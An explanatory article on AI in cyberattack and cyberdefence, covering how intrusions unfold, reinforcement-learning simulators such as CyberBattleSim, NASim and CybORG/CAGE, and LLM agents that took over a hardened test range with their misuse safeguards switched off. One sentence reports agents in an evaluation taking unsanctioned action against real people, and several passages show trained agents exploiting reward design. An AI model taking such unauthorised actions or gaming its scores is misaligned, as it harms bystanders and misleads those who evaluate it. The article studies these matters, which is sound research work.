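# AI in Cyberattack and Cyberdefence, and What Simulated Networks Reveal About Its Development

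## How network attacks and defences work, and where AI is tested on them

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission, usually to steal information, extort money or stop the system working. Cyberdefence is what an organisation does to keep attackers out, detect those who get in and repair the damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in both, to find flaws in software, break into test networks and repair code. Much of what researchers know about these abilities comes from artificial networks, because testing an AI attacker on a working company would be reckless and usually illegal. Some are little more than a diagram with rules, while others copy a company's systems machine by machine. The main question about these networks is how far their results apply to real organisations, and answering it takes some knowledge of what happens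 in an ordinary intrusion.

Intrusions are common. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, not counting attacks they didn't notice.

### An intrusion at a small firm

Analysts divide attacks into different numbers of stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists fifteen goals, from reconnaissance to impact.

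An accountancy practice with thirty staff might have laptops, a server full of client files, another server that holds everyone's accounts and permissions, a backup system, and a device at the edge of the network through which people connect from home. Intruders would probably find it by scanning large parts of the internet, not by singling it out. In Verizon's data on small firms, quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, 38% of victims had compromised credentials and 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices. Among organisations of all sizes, software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the nineteen years of Verizon's annual breach report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a similar share for flaws among the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response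 firm, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in through flaws in 32% of those cases, deceptive phone calls in 11% and email phishing in only 6%.

Suppose the practice's edge device has a known flaw that nobody has patched. The intruders exploit it to gain control of their first machine. They run their own code there, arrange to keep their access if the machine restarts, and try to gain administrator permissions. Often a second group then takes over. In Mandiant's data, the median time between the first break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance.

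One machine rarely holds anything worth a ransom, so the intruders look around the network, collect passwords and use them to sign in to other machines. This spread is called lateral movement, and much AI research on attacks focuses on it. At the practice, the main target is the server that holds accounts and permissions, because whoever controls it can control every machine that relies on it.

The intruders then copy out the client files, or encrypt them and demand payment, or both. Ransomware, the software that encrypts the files, was used in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Kutscher describes how its operators increasingly attack backups too, so that the victim must pay or rebuild. In Mandiant's cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for espionage the median was 122 days.

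### The defender's work

NIST, the US standards institute, divides incident handling into detecting, responding and recovering, and treats preparation as ongoing work that supports all three.

Preparation includes finding and patching flaws. Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, and that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. According to Kutscher, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released. The patching and exploitation figures cover different sets of flaws, but even a firm that patched everything on the day of release would have to catch some intruders after they got in.

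Catching intruders depends on monitoring software, which records what happens on each machine and raises alerts, and on people who decide which alerts matter. Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases and learned of it from outsiders in the rest. Defenders then cut off affected machines, cancel stolen passwords and restore systems from clean backups, if the intruders haven't destroyed them. Each of these steps interrupts work, so responding to a false alarm can itself do harm, for example if the practice disconnects its file server in the last week of the tax year.

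### Which of these jobs AI does

In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another in pursuit of a goal. The term covers two very different kinds of program. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It learns only one task and usually chooses from a fixed set of actions. An LLM agent runs on a large language model, a general system trained on enormous quantities of text, and can operate software tools and read their output. It may need no training on the particular network. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) consider it an advantage of RL that the agent doesn't depend on human assumptions, since attackers exploit the assumptions defenders make. They also acknowledge that RL policies are brittle when conditions change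 even modestly.

Attackers use LLMs at many points in an intrusion. In the median case in Verizon (2026), they had researched or used generative AI for 15 distinct techniques, and Kutscher mentions malicious programs that query a language model while they run. But he declined to call 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches; most intrusions still resulted from human and organisational failures. More recently, in November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose subtitle states that attackers' use of agents "crosses a significant threshold". In tests, LLM agents already do most of an intruder's work unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a hardened imitation of a company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two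 OpenAI models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, took over the network in every completed run.

Defenders use LLMs most visibly to find flaws. Teams in a British pilot used them to search the government's public code for weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. The NCSC's director of operations said at a conference that such models find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). RL researchers have mostly worked on containment, training agents in simulation to watch a network and decide when to scan, isolate or restore a machine.

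### A defender who cannot see the intruder

Containment is a good example of the problem an RL agent has to solve. Researchers call the defending agent blue, the attacker red and the ordinary users green. Hicks and colleagues first model the problem as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ).

S is the set of states, each a complete description of the practice's network at one moment, including which machines the intruders hold. A is the set of actions open to the defender. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network passes to state s′ if the defender takes action a in state s. P accounts for the intruders' moves and the staff's clicks, because everything except the blue agent counts as part of the environment. R is the set of possible rewards, the numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The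 process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

A real defender never sees the state s. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a function O(o | s, a) that gives the probability of each observation o, given the state s and action a. The defender sees alerts, some of them false, and has to choose its actions based on them.

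Suppose there is a 5% chance that intruders control a laptop, and that the monitoring software raises an alert 80% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they do not. After one alert, the probability that they control it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. After a second, independent alert it is about 77%, so a defender that remembers earlier alerts has a large advantage over one that reacts only to the latest.

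Hicks and colleagues give sample rewards of −2 for each step in which a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving things alone. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. After one alert, restoring the laptop scores −1 and leaving it scores −0.49 on average, so the agent leaves it. Now suppose that γ = 0.9, three steps remain, a restored laptop stays clean and an infected one stays infected. Restoring then scores −0.83 and leaving scores −1.33 on average, so the agent restores the laptop. The better response to the same alert therefore depends on γ, which the researcher chooses.

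Designers also choose the rewards. If restoring any host carries a reward of −1, the penalty is the same for a receptionist's laptop as for the file server. If a simulation has no green agents to represent the people who work on the network, the blue agent may learn to protect it by making it useless to them, and still score well.

### From simulator to live network

An RL agent learns by making mistakes, which could disrupt a working firm's network, so researchers train it in a simulator, a program that represents a network by abstract states and rules and runs no real software. In Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a vulnerability is represented by a condition, a probability of success and an outcome, with no actual break-in code. Each attempt takes very few resources, and the researcher can reset the network at will. The abstraction also makes training safer, because nobody can use an attacker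 trained there directly against a real system. But it makes the simulation less realistic. An agent may learn to exploit a quirk of the program or rely on what Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines that no real defender has. The resulting loss of performance outside the simulator is called the sim-to-real gap.

Emulation replaces a simulation's abstract states with virtual machines that run real operating systems and services. A cyber range is an isolated network, usually emulated, for practising attack and defence. The British defence laboratory Dstl supported environments with different levels of realism. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator for quick experiments, and PrimAITE is a more detailed simulator. Imaginary Yak is an emulation, and PalisAIDE runs on both virtual machines and physical hardware.

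Ranges differ from the capture-the-flag tasks on which many AI evaluations have relied, which are self-contained puzzles that the player solves by recovering a hidden string. These puzzles are easy to mark, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that they typically consist of a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and hardly any monitoring. His team instead put many virtual machines, some running Windows, on one powerful server with firewalls between them. Existing ranges were unsuitable because some suppliers had built theirs around the RL agents of the early 2020s, and training ranges for people tended to steer the player towards a single lesson. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are scarce partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

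They also take a lot of time. Experts spent five months on Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the faster model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is modest for a single test of an LLM agent but very slow for trial-and-error learning. Fifty such runs in sequence would take about a month, and on Microsoft's toy network some RL algorithms were still performing poorly after fifty attempts. Keeping tests isolated also takes deliberate work. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

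Some tests use real products instead of a simulated company network. Irregular, the security firm behind *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, has models look for unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Any flaw they find is in a real product, so its realism is not in doubt. But it may be a zero-day, a flaw the maker does not yet know about, which makes the test's output dangerous until somebody fixes it. Finding a flaw in one product also reveals little about whether an agent could find its way around a company's network.

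A live network is a realistic place to test AI because it has real users, years of accumulated clutter and defenders who respond to attacks. But it cannot be reset, so researchers cannot repeat the same week with a different agent, and errors disrupt people's work. Owners can still permit narrow tests, as AISI's engineers did when they used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

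### Four things an artificial network might anticipate

A claim that test environments "saw it coming" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Tests on cyber ranges can most easily show that a capability exists. If an agent takes over a realistic range without help, then agents can do that under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may only have run out of its token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI and Irregular found that recent models succeed more often when evaluators raise this budget.

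Researchers measure how fast a capability grows by comparing models over time on the same tests. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and reports that it doubles every few months and that the doubling is speeding up. Individual ranges soon stop being useful for this comparison, because a range that every new model solves can't show which model is more capable. A model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's small and weakly defended network, in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the much harder Zero Energy.

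The strategies agents adopt depend heavily on what the builders put into the simulated network. An attacker in CyberBattleSim can only use weaknesses that somebody planted. Zero Energy had no planted route, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, so researchers can learn far more from it about how such agents behave. Even there, Zorz notes, a mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. That step resulted from a flaw in the range, so researchers can learn little from it about real companies.

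The hardest thing to predict from these tests is which defences will hold, because the defences have to be present and working during the test. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no response team, human or AI, and its builders had switched off one of Windows' safeguards for stored passwords because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines. In simulated defence, a blue (defending) agent is present, but it often faces a red (attacking) agent with one fixed plan and may learn to beat only that plan. Hicks and colleagues want red agents that vary their behaviour and, where feasible, learn alongside the blue agent, so that it faces opponents it has not already learned to beat.

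## CyberBattleSim: an attack reduced to moves on a graph

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim as free software in April 2021 to study how a network's layout and configuration affect lateral movement, the part of an intrusion in which the attacker spreads from one machine to others. Each run begins after the break-in, when the attacker already controls one machine. To study this spread, Microsoft left out network traffic and working software and represented the network only as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, on which an attack is a series of moves.

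### The parts of the simulator

Each point, or node, is usually a machine, though in some of the sample networks it can be a website, a code repository or a storage account. A node has properties, such as its operating system and installed software, and a value, which the attacker collects as a reward for taking it over. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives example values of 100 for the server that controls a network's accounts and 10 for a workstation. The lines show which nodes can communicate and by which protocol, and firewall rules block some of that traffic.

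The researcher then adds vulnerabilities. Each has a precondition, which is a true-or-false formula about a node's properties, for example that it runs a certain operating system and lacks a certain patch. If the formula is true, an attack succeeds with a fixed probability. A successful attack has one of a few outcomes: the attacker learns a password, discovers another node, learns a node's properties, gains higher permissions or takes the node over. No exploit code runs. The program decides at random whether the attack succeeds, then updates the graph.

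An attacker has three kinds of action. A local attack works on a node the attacker already holds, for example to extract saved passwords. A remote attack targets a node the attacker can see but doesn't hold. A connection uses a password to sign in to another node and take it. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021) explain in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* that a connection succeeds only if the attacker has discovered the node, chosen the right service and obtained a matching password. At the accountancy practice, an attacker on a laptop might use a local attack to find the file server's password and then a connection to take the server. The attacker sees only a small part of the graph at the start, so it has to explore before it can plan.

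Microsoft also supplied a simple defender that scans some nodes at intervals, detects the attacker on them with a fixed probability, and reimages (wipes and reinstalls) any infected machine it finds. Reimaging takes several steps. Ecosyste.ms' *CyberBattleSim*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives sample settings for a ten-node network in which the defender scans two nodes every five steps and detects an infection 60% of the time. Each scan therefore has about a 12% chance of catching any one infected machine, and an attacker has about a 60% chance of keeping that machine for twenty steps. In the same example, the attacker also wins if the network's availability falls below 80%, so a defender that reimaged every machine would lose.

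This defender follows a schedule and never learns. The schedule complicates the attacker's training, because what happens next depends partly on how long ago the last scan was, which the attacker can't observe. *Static Defenders*, part of the documentation for a later version called C-CyberBattleSim, warns that such non-Markovian behaviour can affect whether standard RL algorithms settle on a policy.

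### How Q-learning finds a route

Q-learning, one of the algorithms Microsoft tried, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After every action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the attacker has just received and s′ is the situation it now faces. The discount factor γ multiplies max Q(s′, a′), the highest estimate for any action a′ the attacker could take next. The square bracket is the reward received plus the discounted future reward now expected, minus what the attacker had expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. Since the attacker can't see the whole network, s in practice stands for what it has observed.

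Suppose an attacker must take machine B, worth 10, before it can reach machine C, worth 100. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the first successful run, the estimate for taking B rises to 5 and the estimate for taking C rises to 50. In the second run, the best action after taking B already has an estimate of 50, so the estimate for B becomes 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 50 − 5) = 30. Over many runs, the value of C passes back along the route in this way, and the estimate for B approaches 100.

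With γ = 0.015 it would approach only 11.5, and the attacker would prefer a dead end worth 12. Walter and colleagues used γ = 0.015 for their Q-learning attacker, and the project's sample run uses it too. Goel and colleagues used 0.95, and neither value comes from observing real intruders.

If the attacker always chose the action with the highest estimated value, it would never discover better ones. It therefore acts at random part of the time, typically 90% at first and 10% later. Basic Q-learning stores the estimates in a table, while deep Q-learning uses a neural network, which can also estimate values for new situations.

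### A defender on a two-machine route

Now suppose that each attempt on B or C succeeds half the time. With no defender, the attacker needs two attempts on average for each machine, so reaching C takes four. Then add a defender that restores B with probability q after each failed attempt on C, which forces the attacker to take B again. Let E₀ be the average number of attempts still needed from the start and E₁ the number needed once the attacker holds B:

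E₀ = 1 + ½E₁ + ½E₀

E₁ = 1 + ½[qE₀ + (1 − q)E₁]

The first equation gives E₀ = 2 + E₁. Substituting this into the second gives E₁ = 2 + 2q, so E₀ = 4 + 2q. With q = 0.2 the attacker needs 4.4 attempts on average, and with q = 0.8 it needs 5.6.

Even a defender that restored B after every failure would raise the average only to 6, because half of all attempts on C succeed before it can act. The defender delays the attacker much more when the next machine is difficult to take. If attempts on C succeeded one time in ten, the attacker would need an average of 12 attempts with no defender and 26.4 with q = 0.8.

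If the attacker keeps B's password and can retake B in a single attempt, the average with q = 0.8 falls from 5.6 to 4.8. If a forgotten firewall rule lets the attacker reach C directly from its starting machine, the average is 2 and restoring B has no effect. CyberBattleSim lets researchers study the same questions in networks too large to solve by hand.

### Microsoft's first results

Microsoft's main example was a small network modelled on a capture-the-flag task. An agent choosing actions at random needed about 500 steps to reach the state Microsoft showed. The best possible attack takes about 20, and people playing for the first time averaged about 50. Many of the random agent's attempts failed because a firewall blocked them or the password was wrong. Microsoft said such erratic behaviour should quickly set off alarms in a real company.

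On another toy network, Q-learning gradually improved until it reached what Microsoft called human level. The comparison favours the algorithm because it had played the same fixed network many times, and the human figure was from a first attempt. Microsoft noted that, with practice, a person can memorise the best sequence of moves.

An agent could also memorise the network, so Microsoft tested whether what it learned carried over to a network of a different size. An agent trained on a network of 4 nodes performed very well on one of 10, and vice versa. To do this, it had to use features such as the software on each machine rather than remember each node's position. But the two networks had the same structure, so the experiment was more like attacking the same company after it had added branches than attacking a different company.

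Microsoft reported two difficulties for RL. The first was the number of possible actions. A connection needs a source, a target, a service and a password, so with ten machines, seven services and five known passwords there are 10 × 9 × 7 × 5 = 3,150 possible connections, nearly all of them useless. The second was remembering passwords. RL agents often have no memory of their own, and an attacker may find a password long before it reaches the machine that accepts it.

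### Decoys and trained defenders

Walter and colleagues, who worked for American naval and government research laboratories, added deception to the capture-the-flag network a few months after its release. They used decoys, which looked like real machines but refused every connection, and honeypots, which let the attacker in and contained false passwords. The attacker lost 100 points the first time it touched either.

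Honeypots worked better than decoys. In the experiments that varied the number of decoys, the deep Q-learning attacker took full control in 59% of episodes, compared with 19% in those that varied the number of honeypots. An attacker that chose valid actions at random did just as well as deep Q-learning in both cases. Because so small a network offers few valid actions, a high success rate there is weak evidence that an agent has learned to attack.

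Deceptive machines near the attacker's starting point also hindered it more than those near its goal. With only one decoy, the best position depended partly on which algorithm the attacker used. Walter and colleagues said that none of their findings were unexpected and described the work as a sanity check. The attacker's score fell partly because of a penalty the researchers chose. The fall in its success rate is better evidence, although a human intruder might react differently to a honeypot.

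Two years later, *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) replaced the scheduled defender with one that learns. This defender could reimage a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. Its reward was the attacker's reward with the sign reversed, and it lost 5,000 points if the network's availability fell below 60%.

An attacker trained on an undefended network scored about 321 there. It scored 127 ± 52 (95% confidence interval) against a defender that had trained against random attacks, and 99 ± 23 against one that had trained alongside a learning attacker. Having a trained defender clearly helped, but it is less certain that training alongside an attacker improved the defender, because the two intervals overlap. The defender also received a complete list of infected machines, the kind of "magic" observation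 that Hicks and colleagues warn about. Kunz and colleagues acknowledged that this may have given it an advantage.

Their failed attempts are at least as instructive:

- When they deducted a point for every invalid action, the attacker learned to choose only actions that were always valid. It never tried a connection and scored 0. When invalid actions simply earned nothing, it scored 359.
- In early joint training, the run restarted whenever the defender took too much of the network offline. The attacker rarely got far enough to learn anything, and later scored 6 even on an undefended network. Judged by the contest alone, the defender appeared almost perfect.
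- A defender that acted at random held one attacker to 73 points, while a trained defender allowed the same attacker 138. The random defender did it by shutting down so much of the network that the run ended after 140 steps instead of 2,000.

In each case the score alone was misleading, and the researchers had to look at what the agents had done to interpret it. In further experiments, a defender trained against one attack algorithm performed well against that algorithm but poorly against another. This is a serious weakness because a company can't choose its attackers.

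### What attackers learn on larger networks

Goel and colleagues tracked attackers as they trained on networks of 12, 22, 100 and 500 nodes. Table-based Q-learning, which had worked well in 2021, struggled at 100 nodes and produced no viable result at 500, while deep Q-learning continued to improve. Attackers that began by exploring widely found more nodes and earned more reward than those that quickly settled on whatever had worked, and the gap grew with the size of the network.

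The researchers also recorded which action each attacker came to value most. On the 22-node and 100-node networks, it was cracking a password store on a machine the attacker already controlled. On the 500-node network, it was probing other machines to see whether they ran Windows. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a sensible strategy for a large network, where an attacker needs to explore before it attacks. But the attacker that preferred probing may not have finished learning. These attackers trained for 16,000 steps (40 episodes of 400) regardless of network size, while in the researchers' comparison of algorithms, the attacker on the 500-node network trained for 800,000 steps.

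The three larger networks are also chains of alternating Linux and Windows machines, each of which yields the password for the next, so an attacker that learns to crack password stores there has learned a pattern the designer built in. Goel and colleagues caution that an agent can increase its reward by repeating low-value actions that don't advance the attack, and that a graph of total reward won't show this.

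Other researchers tried to train attackers that could work on networks other than the one they trained on. Most earlier agents received the whole network as a list whose length depended on the number of nodes, so a network of a different size needed a new agent. Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, showed the agent only two nodes at a time, a source and a target. The agent chose an attack between them or moved on to another pair. After training on many varied networks, it found about 80% of the attack paths in new ones within 1,500 steps. Showing two nodes at a time also reduces the number of actions the agent must consider at once, a number that Microsoft had found troublesome.

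*Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) describes a later version that places vulnerabilities in proportions derived from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and bases their effects on published descriptions. It also represents nodes and vulnerabilities as lists of numbers, with similar items given similar numbers, so an agent may be able to apply what it learned about one vulnerability to another. The companies are still synthetic, but their weaknesses depend less on what one researcher imagines.

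### NASim, the earlier simulator

Before CyberBattleSim, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a similar simulator, the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), because researchers had no lightweight, freely available benchmark for automated penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a network to find its weaknesses. An agent in NASim scans machines, exploits vulnerable services and raises its permissions until it controls a set of sensitive machines. Each action reduces its reward. NASim originally had no passwords for the agent to find and reuse. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) lists these among the features that CyberBattleSim added.

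Becker and colleagues extended NASim and trained more than 4,000 agents on three small scenarios. Q-learning solved the simplest stage of one scenario, and deep Q-learning failed at every stage. A third algorithm, A3C, solved all three scenarios, including variations it had not seen, and needed fewer actions than a hand-written decision tree. Goel and colleagues found almost the reverse for deep Q-learning in CyberBattleSim, which is a reason to be cautious about naming a best algorithm from either simulator.

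Size remains a difficulty. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, rebuilt NASim to run up to 80 times faster and trained agents on networks of up to 40 machines. With four types of scan, two operating systems, three vulnerable services and three vulnerable processes, the number of actions is

40 × (4 + 2 × (3 + 3)) = 640

After a billion training steps, one standard algorithm solved about 15% of these networks and another about 37%. Simon and colleagues concluded that neither had learned a meaningful policy. But the choice of training networks made a large difference. On densely connected networks of 26 machines, an agent with memory solved about 19% when trained on randomly chosen networks, and more than 90% when the training method selected the networks from which the agent could still learn most. Some of the poor results on large networks may therefore reflect poor training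 rather than a limit of RL. None of the agents faced a defender, because NASimJax leaves out detection and response.

### Abstraction as a safeguard

Microsoft presented the simulator's simplicity as a protection against misuse, and this is correct for the trained agent. The agent's policy might select vulnerability 3 for use against node 5, which means nothing outside the graph. To attack a company, someone would have to supply working exploits, match real machines to nodes, and translate each move into commands. Anyone able to do all that would gain only a suggested order of attack from the agent.

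The protection weakens as simulators become more realistic. Terranova and colleagues wanted to bring their model "closer to practical deployment" for defenders, but real vulnerability data makes it more practical for attackers too. Other projects connect simulated training to virtual machines. CybORG's developers, for instance, ran agents trained in simulation against a small emulated network. The abstraction restricts defenders as much as attackers, since a blue agent that has learned to reimage node 5 cannot protect a real server unless somebody builds the same translation for it.

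The argument also dates from a time when researchers expected dangerous attacking agents to come from RL in simulators. The LLM agents that took over Zero Energy needed no training on a graph, so keeping simulators abstract does little to contain them, though it is still a sensible, if narrow, precaution for RL research.

### What moves on a graph could anticipate

CyberBattleSim could help researchers predict how the arrangement of a network affects an intruder's spread. A researcher can remove a stored password, block a connection or move a decoy, run the attack thousands of times and compare the results. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Microsoft's example doesn't show that a real intruder needs 20 steps, but if removing one password doubles the length of every route, that password probably deserves attention in a real network with the same connections.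 The comparison depends on the accuracy of the network map, and a company is likely to leave out firewall rules it has forgotten.

The simulator was less suited to predicting how defenders would fare. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) notes that its abstraction limits how faithfully it can represent defensive responses. The simulator's original defender detects infections at random and has no ambiguous alerts to interpret.

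CyberBattleSim contained only planted vulnerabilities, so researchers could not use it to anticipate the discovery of new flaws. Later simulators have only partly changed this. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) includes zero-days, which lets researchers study how a defender should prepare for a flaw it doesn't know about. But the attacker is still given the flaw and doesn't have to find it in a program's code.

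CyberBattleSim also could not show whether an agent can use real tools, because a connection in the simulator succeeds or fails in a single step. On a working network, the attacker has to choose a program, give it the right instructions, interpret its output and try something else when it fails for an unexpected reason. LLM agents turned out to be good at this, but the simulator never required it.

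## Simulated defence: CybORG, the CAGE Challenges and what their scores measure

Microsoft built CyberBattleSim to study attackers, and its original defender only followed a schedule. Much of the research on training defenders uses another simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), in which red, blue and green agents act on the same network.

Since 2021 the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, has run contests on CybORG called the CAGE Challenges. Entrants submit a blue agent, and the organisers score it against red agents written for the scenario. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three challenges, two on a small company network and one on a network of drones. The fourth, CAGE 4, closed in May 2024 and was the first in which a team of agents defended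 a company network. Because researchers now use it to compare trained defenders, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examines what its scores mean.

### How an entry could do well in CAGE 2

The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines, and the attacker's target is one server. One attacker, B-line, is programmed with the quickest route to that server, while another, Meander, works through the network one part at a time. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), each entry faced three attackers in runs of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and its score was the sum of all the rewards. An entrant could therefore do well by learning to recognise the organisers' attackers. One of the top two entries, from Cardiff, had one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a rule for choosing between them.

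*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested the Cardiff entry against slower versions of the same attackers, which had a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. These should have been easier to stop, but the entry mistook the slow Meander for B-line and used the wrong policy, and in the worst case its score fell by 1,982%.

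King and colleagues also shuffled the order in which the simulator lists the machines, without changing the network. A version of their own defender that relied on a fixed list then did about as badly as an agent acting at random. The scores of two versions that treated the network as a graph changed by less than 2%.

### The network and rules of CAGE 4

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the CAGE 4 network, which has eight zones. The headquarters has public-access, admin and office zones. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The last zone belongs to a contractor and is where the attacker starts. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, so the whole network has 32 to 128 machines. The simulator draws new numbers for each run. Four of the five blue agents guard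 one deployed zone each, the fifth guards all three headquarters zones, and no agent guards the contractor's zone.

A run, or episode, lasts 500 steps and has three phases: planning, Mission A and Mission B. During a mission, certain operational zones must be cut off and restricted zones are allowed only limited connections. The blue agents may therefore need to block traffic that was legitimate during planning.

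Each blue agent sees only its own part of the network and can send the others one byte per step, which is eight yes-or-no signals. The organisers didn't specify what the signals mean. Castro and colleagues used five signals to show whose zone suspicious activity came from, two for the severity of any infection in the sender's own zone, and one to show that the sender was busy.

The scripted red agent picks a machine at random, then chooses an action with probabilities that depend on how far its attack on that machine has progressed. If it has full control but hasn't finished exploring the surrounding zone, it explores half the time. Otherwise it either degrades the machine's services or carries out "Impact", the most damaging action. The green agents do their own work and use the network's services. Their work sets off false alerts, and occasionally one of them falls for a phishing email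 and lets the attacker in.

The reward consists only of penalties, which the defenders receive when green agents lose work or can't reach services, and when the attacker completes an Impact action. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. Castro and colleagues object that real attackers often compromise systems without affecting availability. Under these rules, the defenders would lose almost no points if an intruder quietly copied every client file at the accountancy practice and then left.

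### One infected machine, from alert to restoration

If a user in the office zone falls for a phishing email, the attacker can gain that user's permissions on the machine. The headquarters agent may receive an alert, but the simulator shows each alert only at the step when it occurs, so a defender without memory no longer has it at the next step.

Some defenders therefore keep a list of machines that have raised alerts, and take a machine off the list only after treating it. When Rice and colleagues kept such a list against the standard attacker, only 28.5% of the machines on it were infected at any given time, compared with about 21% of all defended machines. The list also missed nearly half of the infected machines.

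The agent can look for malicious files with Analyse, which takes two steps. If it finds any, it can try to evict the attacker with Remove or Restore. Remove takes three steps and stops the attacker's processes, but it doesn't work if the attacker has gained administrator permissions. Restore takes five steps and removes the attacker completely, but the user can't work on the machine in the meantime.

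Analysing and then restoring a machine takes seven steps, during which the agent can do nothing else in its three zones. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* puts the attacker's shortest route from discovering a machine to disrupting it at ten steps, and phishing lets the attacker skip several of them. Restoring the machine immediately, without analysing it first, may prevent the damage, but the agent risks acting on a false alert.

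CybORG also lacks some responses that human defenders use. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added isolating and patching to CAGE 2, and an RL agent learned to defend the changed network about as well as the original. Their isolation is realistic, because it cuts a machine off without evicting the attacker, who can continue once the machine is reconnected. Their patches are less realistic. Each patch raises a machine's protection by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each attack lowers it by 0.35, whereas attacks don't wear down a real patch.

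### How KEEP and H-MARL Expert choose their actions

Two trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard baselines in CAGE 4. Both learned their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that adjusts a policy's action probabilities in small steps.

KEEP, by King and colleagues, represents the network as a graph in which each machine has a list of numbers describing the agent's information about it. A graph neural network averages each machine's numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result using weights learned in training. After two rounds, a machine's numbers also reflect the condition of machines two connections away. KEEP adds a summary of the whole graph so that it can compare problems in different parts of the network.

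The network then gives a score v(i, a) to each action a on each machine i, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i, a) = exp(v(i, a)) / Σ exp(v(j, b))

The sum covers every available action b on every machine j. If there were only three options, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, KEEP would choose them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. It picks its action at random according to these probabilities, so it can respond differently to the same situation. A new machine adds more scores to the list, so KEEP can defend networks of different sizes without retraining. It scores the actions that block or allow traffic using the numbers at both ends of a connection.

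*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes H-MARL, in which a master policy chooses between sub-policies trained separately for tasks such as investigating the network and recovering machines. In the Expert version, the master policy is a fixed rule, written by people, that switches the agent from investigation to recovery if it has found malicious files on a machine. In the Meta version, the master policy is also trained. Expert did better, scoring −129.53 to Meta's −181.62.

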